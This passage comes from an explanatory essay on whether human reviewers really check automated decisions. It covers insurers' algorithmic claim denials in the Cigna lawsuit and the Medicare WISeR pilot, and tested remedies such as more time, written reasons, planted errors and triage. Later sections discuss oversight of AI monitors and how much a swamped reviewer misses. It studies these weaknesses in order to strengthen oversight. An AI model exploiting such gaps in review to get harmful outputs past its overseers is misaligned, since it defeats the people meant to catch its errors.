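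A legal duty also lets patients try to prove that the insurer breached it. If the law requires a physician to consider the patient's history, a court can ask for records showing whether that happened, as the judge in the Lokken case did. Without such a duty, the insurer could reply that its software was accurate and that nobody was required to read the file.

The physician who signs a denial may be blamed for a poor review without having the power to do a better one. A medical director who refuses to hurry can end up on a performance improvement plan, as Debby Day did at Cigna, while the managers who set the target don't sign the denials.

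Ten minutes of a physician's time at $150 an hour also costs the insurer $25, which is little compared with a $20,000 operation but a lot compared with a $100 blood test. An insurer might therefore pay small claims without review, which suits patients but means paying for some useless tests. If the software is usually right, many reviews will not change the decision.

### *Kisting-Leung v. Cigna*

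A California lawsuit tests whether a physician's signature is enough. Patients sued Cigna in July 2023 over PXDX, the system behind its batch denials. In an amended complaint quoted by Courthouse News, they accused Cigna of failing to review claims in the "thorough," "fair," and "objective" manner that California requires.

Judge Dale Drozd let part of the case go ahead in March 2025, but on other grounds. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants’ Motion to Dismiss* (2025) first considers Cigna's own plans, which promised that a medical director would decide whether care was necessary. Cigna argued that it had kept this promise because doctors used the system, but Drozd rejected a reading of the plans that would let an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button."

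Drozd also relied on a California statute, older than SB 1120, that allows only a licensed physician or another competent licensed professional to deny care as medically unnecessary. The patients alleged that Cigna's doctors spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each request. If so, Drozd reasoned, the doctors couldn't even oversee the algorithm, let alone make the decision.

Cigna argued that ERISA overrode the state law. Drozd disagreed because ERISA leaves states free to regulate insurance, and this law changes what insurers may sell. For example, Californians can no longer accept decisions made by software in return for a lower premium. Drozd added that requiring a professional's review makes it more likely that insurers will pay more claims.

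The ruling assumed that the patients' allegations were true, as a judge must at that stage, and Cigna (2025) has since denied that its decisions on their insurance claims violated ERISA. Drozd dismissed all the patients' claims for unpaid benefits because they hadn't identified the plan terms that entitled them to payment. Three of the six also couldn't challenge PXDX itself, because they hadn't answered Cigna's evidence that it didn't use the system on their insurance claims. The other three could still seek an order changing how Cigna handles claims, without proving that Cigna owed them money.

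The order doesn't test the thorough, fair and objective standard or specify how long a review must take. The question was easy because reviews averaged 1.2 seconds. It would be much harder if a physician opened the file and spent four minutes on it, the handle time for prior authorizations in Cigna's spreadsheets. The patients would then probably have to show what the physician skipped.

Such evidence may exist. By August 2026, Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages and its witnesses had begun to testify, according to *Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). In it, both sides asked the court to give the patients until 29 October 2026 to seek class-action status and Cigna until January 2027 to respond. An earlier schedule set the trial for 30 November 2027. The March 2025 order appears to be the latest ruling on the substance of the case.

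### Medicare's WISeR trial

Traditional Medicare, in which the government pays medical bills directly, used to require advance approval for only a short list of services. In January 2026, CMS began a trial, the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model, that added 13 more in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. It is due to run until the end of 2031. In each state, a private company uses AI to help review requests for services such as epidural steroid injections and implanted nerve stimulators.

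Some evidence supports prior authorization. CMS's *Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model Request for Applications (RFA)* (2025) cites an earlier programme that required approval for regular ambulance trips. An evaluation of that programme found no harm to patients' access to care or its quality. Medicare spending on five outpatient services, including Botox injections and eyelid surgery, fell from $51 million in the last six months of 2019 to $35 million in the same months of 2023, and CMS attributes part of the fall to prior authorization.

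A provider doesn't have to request approval in advance, but the company then reviews the claim before Medicare pays it. Under CMS's *WISeR Participant Guide* (2026), a company that wants to refuse a request must first have a clinician conduct a medical review and "confirm that it does not meet Medicare coverage criteria." The clinician is therefore confirming a refusal the company has already reached, perhaps with software. Under the guide, the company should answer within three days, or two in urgent cases. The guide sets no maximum caseload or minimum review time and doesn't require a log of the clinician's minutes. The companies' individual agreements with CMS take precedence over the guide and could add such terms.

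One provision does reduce the number of cases. A provider becomes exempt from review for at least a year if it has submitted at least ten requests and the company has approved at least 90 percent of them. The first exemptions were due in July 2026.

### How the companies earn money

Medicare's regular contractors are paid for the cost of their reviews, as a document reproduced by congress.wiki (2026) explains. The WISeR companies get a share of what Medicare saves when they refuse something. In simplified form:

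payment = typical cost of the service × (1 − discount) × 25% × quality multiplier

The discount is the share of such claims that Medicare's contractors already refused in 2025. The quality multiplier is 100, 95 or 90 percent.

Suppose a procedure typically costs Medicare $2,000 and the discount is 10 percent. A refusal then earns the company $450 with the highest quality score or $405 with the lowest, and an approval earns nothing. A company with 10,000 such refusals would lose $450,000 by falling from the highest score to the lowest, but about 1,100 more refusals would make up the loss.

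CMS has other ways to discourage wrongful refusals. Its *WISeR Model Payment Methodology* says the agency audits decisions, takes back payments when an appeal succeeds, and can withhold payment or remove a company from the trial. A company also gets only one payment per patient and service, however often the provider resubmits the request, and must pay for each new review, which gives it an incentive to decide correctly the first time. But this incentive depends on providers contesting wrongful refusals, because the company keeps the money if they give up.

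The quality score covers both accuracy and timeliness, so a company that slowed down to catch more errors could gain points for accuracy but lose some for missing the three-day target.

None of this shows that individual clinicians are paid to refuse care. A company could pay them a fixed salary and give them plenty of time to review each case. But the guide leaves both decisions to the company, which profits from refusals and pays for every extra minute of review.

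### Delays and denials

The best public evidence on WISeR comes from a lawsuit by the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group. *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare’s AI Prior Authorization Experiment* (Cohen, 2026) introduced about 1,000 pages of CMS records in September. One request had gone unanswered for 83 days, and many others missed the three-day target.

Before the launch, Innovaccer, the company assigned to Ohio, told CMS that its software wasn't ready. According to EFF, Innovaccer concluded that "auto-affirming is the only path available", so it planned to approve every request until the software worked. The clinician rule allows this because only denials need a clinician. The rule makes approval the easy option for a company that can't review cases properly, even though the company earns nothing from approvals.

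*New Records Obtained by EFF Expose More Problems with Medicare’s AI Experiment* (Cohen and Guariglia, 2026) describes more than 800 further pages that EFF released in October, including letters that CMS sent to four of the six companies between January and March. *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* (Hanson) reports that Genzeon, in New Jersey, had 459 cases waiting for a decision letter, some for as long as 23 days. Zyter, in Arizona, had sent no decision letters. CMS questioned "denial patterns" at Virtix Health in Washington and threatened to withhold payments from Innovaccer because its online portal was late.

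Genzeon said it had fixed most causes of its backlog. Zyter said its problems were technical and hadn't affected clinical review. Hanson points out that the letters don't establish that any patient lost necessary care.

Patients and hospitals did lose time. *Medicare's AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* (Tahir, 2026) describes Bill Curry, an Oklahoma cattle farmer who gets injections for back pain. He learned on arriving at the clinic that he needed approval and had to return about a month later. The two trips took ten hours on the road. In an April survey of 16 Washington hospitals, approval alone took four to eight weeks for procedures that used to take about two weeks to complete. The *WISeR Snapshot Report* from Senator Cantwell's office adds that hospitals had hired staff to handle the requests.

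Published counts of refusals conflict. EFF says two companies refused more than 20,000 requests in the first three months, and that Virtix refused more than it approved. *His Back Injection Entered Original Medicare's New AI Review* (Terzo, 2026) gives a total of 5,944 for two companies, citing the same release of records. Neither figure shows how many refusals were wrong. CMS chose these services because it considers them prone to waste and fraud, and a company can refuse a request because documents are missing.

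Figures from Texas suggest that clinicians may be changing many decisions. PYMNTS's *Medicare Tests AI Prior Authorization in Six States*, citing Washington Post Intelligence, reports that about 62 percent of requests there are approved on first submission, rising to 84 percent after physician review. If physicians reviewed the remaining 38 percent without new information, they approved 22 of every 38 cases, or 58 percent, and so were not accepting the initial decisions by default. But if providers sent in missing records before the review, the physicians may have approved more requests because the files were more complete.

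In May, the Government Accountability Office found that the notice launching WISeR "effectively transfers decision-making authority" over some claims to the companies, and that CMS should have submitted it to Congress first. In July, the Senate voted 50 to 46 against taking up a repeal. Hanson reports that the trial is running under a stopgap spending law that expires on 11 December 2026.

### What regulators can and can't see

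Regulators collect a lot of data on how quickly insurers answer and how often they refuse. Since 2026, Medicare Advantage plans have had to publish the shares of prior authorization requests they approve, deny, and approve after an appeal, along with the average time to a decision. CMS said it might require similar reports from the WISeR companies. Maryland asks insurers to report whether they used AI in a denial, and California and Texas can inspect the software.

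The time to a decision is a poor measure of the review, because a request may spend nearly all of that time in a queue. A regulator would need to know how many cases each clinician closes in a day, how long the patient's file was open, and how often clinicians reject a proposed denial to find out whether they really review denials. None of the rules described here requires insurers to publish these figures.

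EFF's list of released WISeR records includes the companies' agreements with CMS, a guide to audits and quality scores, and weekly status reports on the number of requests and the timeliness of decisions. The list doesn't mention records of how long clinicians spent on each case. In June, Democrats in Congress asked CMS for more data (Olsen, 2026, *Democrats push for more data on Medicare AI prior authorization pilot*).

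The most useful data on how accurate denials are predate these rules. In 2022, the health department's inspector general published a review of 250 prior authorization denials that 15 of the largest Medicare Advantage companies had issued in one week of June 2019. Physicians and coverage experts re-examined the files and found that 13 percent of the requests met Medicare's coverage rules, so the plans should have approved them. Repeating the review on recent denials would show whether that share has fallen since 2024, though other changes in the plans could also explain a fall.

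No regulator appears to have published a penalty for a hurried clinician review under the newer state laws. Most of these laws are less than two years old, and insurers may be complying or regulators may lack the records to tell whether they are. In the Cigna and UnitedHealth cases, the evidence about how reviewers worked came from leaks and lawsuits.

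## What makes reviewers check more?

A law can require a physician's signature on every denial and still leave the quota in place. To get reviewers to check more, an employer or regulator has to change the time per case, the paperwork, the audits, the scores or the number of cases. Another option is to drop reviews that nobody has time to do.

Hardly any field trials have tested these changes. None from 2025 or 2026 seems to have randomly varied reviewers' quotas and counted the errors the reviewers caught. Most of the evidence therefore comes from related fields, and the worked example with invented figures fills some of the gaps. In that example, a reviewer has 19.2 seconds for each of 1,500 cases, 75 of the recommendations are wrong, and the reviewer catches about 13 of them.

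### More time per case

Extra time helps reviewers who want to check but can't. With twice as long per case, the reviewer in the example catches about 30 errors instead of 13. That requires a second eight-hour shift, or about 28 minutes of paid time for each additional error caught. The extra time is worth it if the error would have ended someone's nursing-home care, but perhaps not if it would have deleted a joke.

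The best-known argument against longer reviews comes from patent law. In *Rational Ignorance at the Patent Office*, Lemley (2001) noted that at most about 2 percent of patents lead to a lawsuit, and guessed that owners sue over or earn royalties from only about 5 percent. He argued that examining the rest more carefully would mostly waste money, and that courts can spend hundreds of hours on the few that matter.

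Frakes and Wasserman (2019), in *Irrational Ignorance at the Patent Office*, replaced some of Lemley's guesses with estimates from their data on promoted examiners. Both calculations double the time per application:

| Yearly effect of doubling examination time | Lemley | Frakes and Wasserman |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in patents granted | 10% | 27% |
| Cost | $1,520 million | $660 million |
| Saved on later disputes and licensing | $262 million | $603 million |
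| Saved on applicants' legal fees | None | $301 million |
| Net result | Loss of $1,258 million | Gain of $244 million |

The results also differ because the analyses count different costs. Lemley calculated that even a 46 percent fall in litigated and licensed patents would save only $1.21 billion, less than the cost. That cost included higher legal fees for applicants, while Frakes and Wasserman counted only the patent office's payroll. They expect applicants to save money, because better early reviews would mean fewer rounds of argument.

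That saving is the weakest part of their estimate. IPWatchdog's *Professors Brief Capitol Hill Staffers on Proposal to Weed Out 'Bad Patents'*, a hostile article from a patent news site, notes that Frakes and Wasserman "heavily discount" it. Without it, the benefits fall slightly short of the cost. But neither calculation includes the higher prices people pay because of invalid patents, which could easily make up the difference. A law professor writing on Jotwell, a site that reviews new legal scholarship, asks whether the office could hire enough good examiners and suggests randomized pilots to settle such questions.

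Lemley's argument also depends on someone having the money and motive to challenge a mistake later. According to IPBiz's *Further criticism of Lemley's "rational ignorance" at the USPTO* (2004), Joseph Farrell and Robert Merges argued that patent owners and their challengers often have very unequal incentives to fight. A patient who is denied a $350 blood test has even less reason to go to court than a patent challenger does.

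Giving reviewers more time does not always make them check more. Managers may fill the extra time with harder cases, and reviewers may not use all of it, as happened in the hotel-review experiment.

### Reasons for every decision

If an override needs a written reason and an approval doesn't, an employer can remove the difference by requiring a reason for both. Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec (2026), in *Think Before You Accept*, tested this with students in a data science course. Each student wrote a short research proposal and received eight AI suggestions for improving it. Four were sound, and the others recommended a made-up or misapplied theory, an irrelevant data source, a faulty interpretation of the results and an unsuitable structure.

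The researchers randomly assigned 65 students to accept or reject each suggestion, and 64 to also give a written reason each time.

| | Choice only | Choice and reason |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed suggestions accepted | 65% | 41% |
| Sound suggestions accepted | 81% | 86% |
| Students who accepted all eight | 31% | 16% |
| Median time for the other students | 121 seconds | 297 seconds |

The students who wrote reasons accepted about as many sound suggestions as the others, so they didn't just become more negative. In a third group, students could accept the whole list at once, and 32 percent did. Requiring a separate click for each suggestion therefore seems to have achieved very little by itself.

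Many of the reasons students gave had little substance. Students who accepted flawed suggestions wrote things like "worth adding", and some rejected every flawed suggestion with the same phrase, "Not really necessary". Only 14 students who rejected the made-up theory mentioned a factual error. Most of the others who gave a substantive reason said the theory didn't fit their argument, so they might have accepted a made-up theory that did.

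Tao and colleagues can't separate the effect of writing a reason from that of spending longer on the decision. Being asked for a reason may also have made students suspect that some suggestions were bad. Half of the suggestions were bad, a far higher share than in most review queues, and the activity was ungraded. Paid reviewers might take the task more seriously, or they might start reusing a stock phrase within the first week.

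The biggest difference is that the students had no quota. Their time per suggestion rose from about 15 seconds to 37, and a moderator with 19.2 seconds doesn't have that long. Suppose the office in the worked example replaces its three-minute override note with a 10-second reason for every decision. Opening the case, confirming it and writing the reason take 15 seconds, so the reviewer can check only 7 percent of cases and catches about 4 errors instead of 13. A reviewer who pastes in a stock phrase in two seconds catches about 12, but the reasons are worthless. Asking for reasons in a random tenth of cases would add only one second per case on average, though nobody seems to have tested whether that is enough to make people think.

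The closest evidence on paid professionals comes from doctors who prescribe antibiotics. In *Behavioral interventions to reduce inappropriate antibiotic prescribing*, researchers set the prescribing software to ask for a reason when a doctor ordered an antibiotic for certain respiratory infections. Other clinicians could see the reason in the patient's record. If the doctor left it blank, the record showed that the doctor had given no justification. Doctors who cancelled the order did not have to give a reason.

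This pilot found no significant effect. *The effectiveness of behavioral economics-informed interventions on physician behavioral change*, a review of such trials, reports that a larger trial with the same methods cut inappropriate prescribing by 7 percentage points. Here one choice deliberately required more paperwork than the other, as it would if an insurer required reasons only for denials. Doctors could avoid the prompt by recording a different diagnosis, much as Polish counsellors chose answers that produced the profile they wanted.

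### Audits and planted errors

Approving by default is safe for reviewers as long as nobody checks their approvals. Auditing only overrides strengthens the incentive to approve, because reviewers then face extra scrutiny only when they disagree with the system. Auditing a sample of approvals as well removes that imbalance, but where errors are rare, auditors have to re-check many correct decisions to find a few bad ones.

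Planted errors are more efficient. If the reviewer in the worked example received 20 of them, the chance of missing all 20 would be about 2.5 percent, so a reviewer who catches none is probably checking even less than the quota allows. Airport software similarly adds an image of a gun or a bomb to the X-ray of a real bag, and screeners who spot it learn at once that it was a test. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* reports that screeners whose monthly results fall below a standard must take more training, and that planted targets can help people find rare real ones.

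The tests have to look real. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) warn in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* that visible flaws in the added images could make the system less effective, because screeners could learn to spot the flaws instead of the weapons.

Planted errors can also be too easy. *Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?* (2026) describes automated checks on software that answers questions from a database. Four of the checks stopped every planted error of their kind, and the others stopped 70 to 90 percent. But the whole system stopped only 43.7 percent of the wrong answers the software actually produced. Human reviewers may show a similar gap. *TRUST* (2025), a proposal for auditing the reasoning of AI models, suggests planting errors at three levels of difficulty. Reviewers who check should approve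 more of the hard errors than the easy ones, while those who approve everything will have nearly the same approval rate at every level.

To account for false alarms as well, Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, use a standard measure:

d′ = z(share of errors caught) − z(share of correct cases rejected)

The function z converts a share into a distance from the middle of a bell curve. A reviewer who catches 50 percent of errors and wrongly rejects 5 percent of correct cases scores 1.645. A reviewer who catches 79 percent of errors and wrongly rejects 20 percent of correct cases gets the same score, because that reviewer is more suspicious but no better at telling the two apart.

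A test with 100 errors and 100 correct cases gives a score with a standard error of about 0.25. A moderator could review those 200 cases in about an hour, but a medical director who closes 84 cases a day would need more than two days. Unless the employer lowers the quota to allow for the tests, they will reduce the time available for checking real cases.

*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) notes that medical laboratories must analyse samples with known but undisclosed results alongside patients' samples or face sanctions. At companies that develop the most advanced AI, outside testers have planted failures to see what automated monitors miss. But nobody has run or published a comparable test of the people who review what those monitors flag.

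Planting errors among the cases gives reviewers a reason to check and can correct misplaced trust in the automated decisions, but it doesn't give reviewers more time. If the quota makes careful checking impossible, planting errors mostly punishes reviewers for the manager's choice of quota. A manager could instead use the results to set the quota, lowering it until reviewers catch an acceptable share of the planted errors.

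### Scores without a speed target

An employer can also stop rewarding speed. In October 2022, the American pharmacy chain Walgreens removed all task-based metrics from its pharmacy staff's performance reviews. The company said this would let its more than 24,000 pharmacists focus more on patients (Pharmacy Times, *Walgreens Sharpens Focus on Patient Care and Experience*). According to a US government summary of Kaplan (2022), *Walgreens will stop judging its pharmacy staffers by how fast they work*, the aim was to reduce burnout and prescription mistakes.

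No published comparison seems to show whether errors fell. Healthcare Brew (2022) linked the decision to a shortage of pharmacists and reported that Walgreens was also opening robot-powered centres to fill prescriptions. Any change in errors could therefore have several causes.

The work remained after the metric was dropped. In October 2023, some Walgreens pharmacy staff walked out over conditions they considered dangerous for patients. Organisers estimated the walkouts affected more than 300 of nearly 9,000 stores, while the company said no more than a dozen pharmacies had disruptions (WPR, 2023). A reviewer without a speed score can still face a long queue with nobody to share it.

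Rewarding reviewers for correct decisions instead of fast ones requires a way to tell which decisions are correct, such as good audits or test cases with planted errors. A bonus for every error caught, with no penalty for false alarms, would give reviewers an incentive to reject every automated decision.

### Fewer cases

If software decides the clear cases alone, people have more time for the doubtful ones. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares a system that sends a person five actions a day for approval with one that sends five hundred. In the second system, a harmful action late in the day is likely to slip through. The paper's results come from modelling, and it didn't test human reviewers.

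Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, ran workshops in which experts had 20 minutes to check an AI's grades for 82 exam answers, less than 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer and found this frustrating and ineffective. They felt better about concentrating on borderline grades, but this doesn't show that they caught more mistakes.

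The gain can be large if the software can identify the cases it is likely to get wrong. Suppose the software in the worked example decides 1,200 of the 1,500 cases without review, and the remaining 300 contain 45 of the 75 errors. The reviewer now has 96 seconds per case, enough to check them all, and catches 36 errors instead of 13. The other 39 errors go through, including 30 in the cases nobody reviews.

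Cutting staff can cancel the gain, as in the earlier example of AI taking over the easy posts. If four out of five reviewers were cut, those left would again handle 1,500 cases a shift, all of them doubtful. They would catch about 8 percent of all errors, down from 17 percent before the change.

The software may also assign high confidence to wrong answers. In the database study, the system held back 43.7 percent of wrong answers, but also a third to two-fifths of the correct answers used for comparison. If reviewers had been sent the answers it held back, they would have seen only a slightly higher share of errors than average. Someone therefore has to check a random sample of the cases that the software decides alone.

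Reviewers can lose skill as well. Gan and Gan cite a study of colonoscopies performed without AI. Doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4 percent of these procedures before their clinics introduced AI and in 22.4 percent afterwards. The study was observational, so the patients or the doctors' effort may also have changed. Nuclear regulators guard against skill loss by requiring reactor operators to work a minimum number of shifts every quarter. Gan and Gan suggest a similar minimum of unaided checking for reviewers, which would take up some of the time the automation saved.

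### Dropping the nominal reviewer

If reviewers approve everything, their signatures add delay and expense, and make it look as if someone checked. An organisation could remove the reviewers and spend the money on audits and an easy appeals process. People may even make the results worse. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe an experiment in which participants predicted more accurately with an algorithm's advice than without it, but still did significantly worse than the algorithm alone. Meta makes a similar argument about its newer moderation systems.

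The best field evidence against this comes from *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025), which studied 4,681 cases in an American child-protection agency where teams of about five decided which reports to investigate. The teams could consult an algorithm's risk score for a random set of families. Children in those families had 21 percent fewer hospital admissions for injuries, although the agency investigated about as many families as before.

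The teams' notes suggest that the score drew their attention to what had changed in a family, and they didn't simply follow it. For legal and practical reasons, Grimon and Mills couldn't let the algorithm decide alone, but their simulations suggest that it would have done worse than the teams did with its help. The trial varied access to the score but not the workload. Its teams could also discuss each case and use information the algorithm lacked, so the result is weak evidence that a moderator with 19 seconds and a highlighted word can review a decision well.

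Removing reviewers would break the law in some places, including California for medical denials. It would also leave more errors to be corrected on appeal, and many people never appeal. An organisation that did this would need to re-check a random sample of uncontested decisions and have the power to stop the software if the sample contained too many errors.

Where the law allows it, the same staff might catch more errors by fully checking a random sample instead of confirming every case. In the worked example, the reviewer spends about two hours of each shift just opening and confirming cases. Without that duty, the reviewer could fully check about 400 cases and correct 16 errors instead of 13, and nobody would claim that a person had reviewed the other 1,100. But the reviewer who glanced at every case and checked only the odd-looking ones caught 40 percent of the errors, or 30. An organisation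 should find out how many errors its reviewers catch by glancing before it stops having them open every case.
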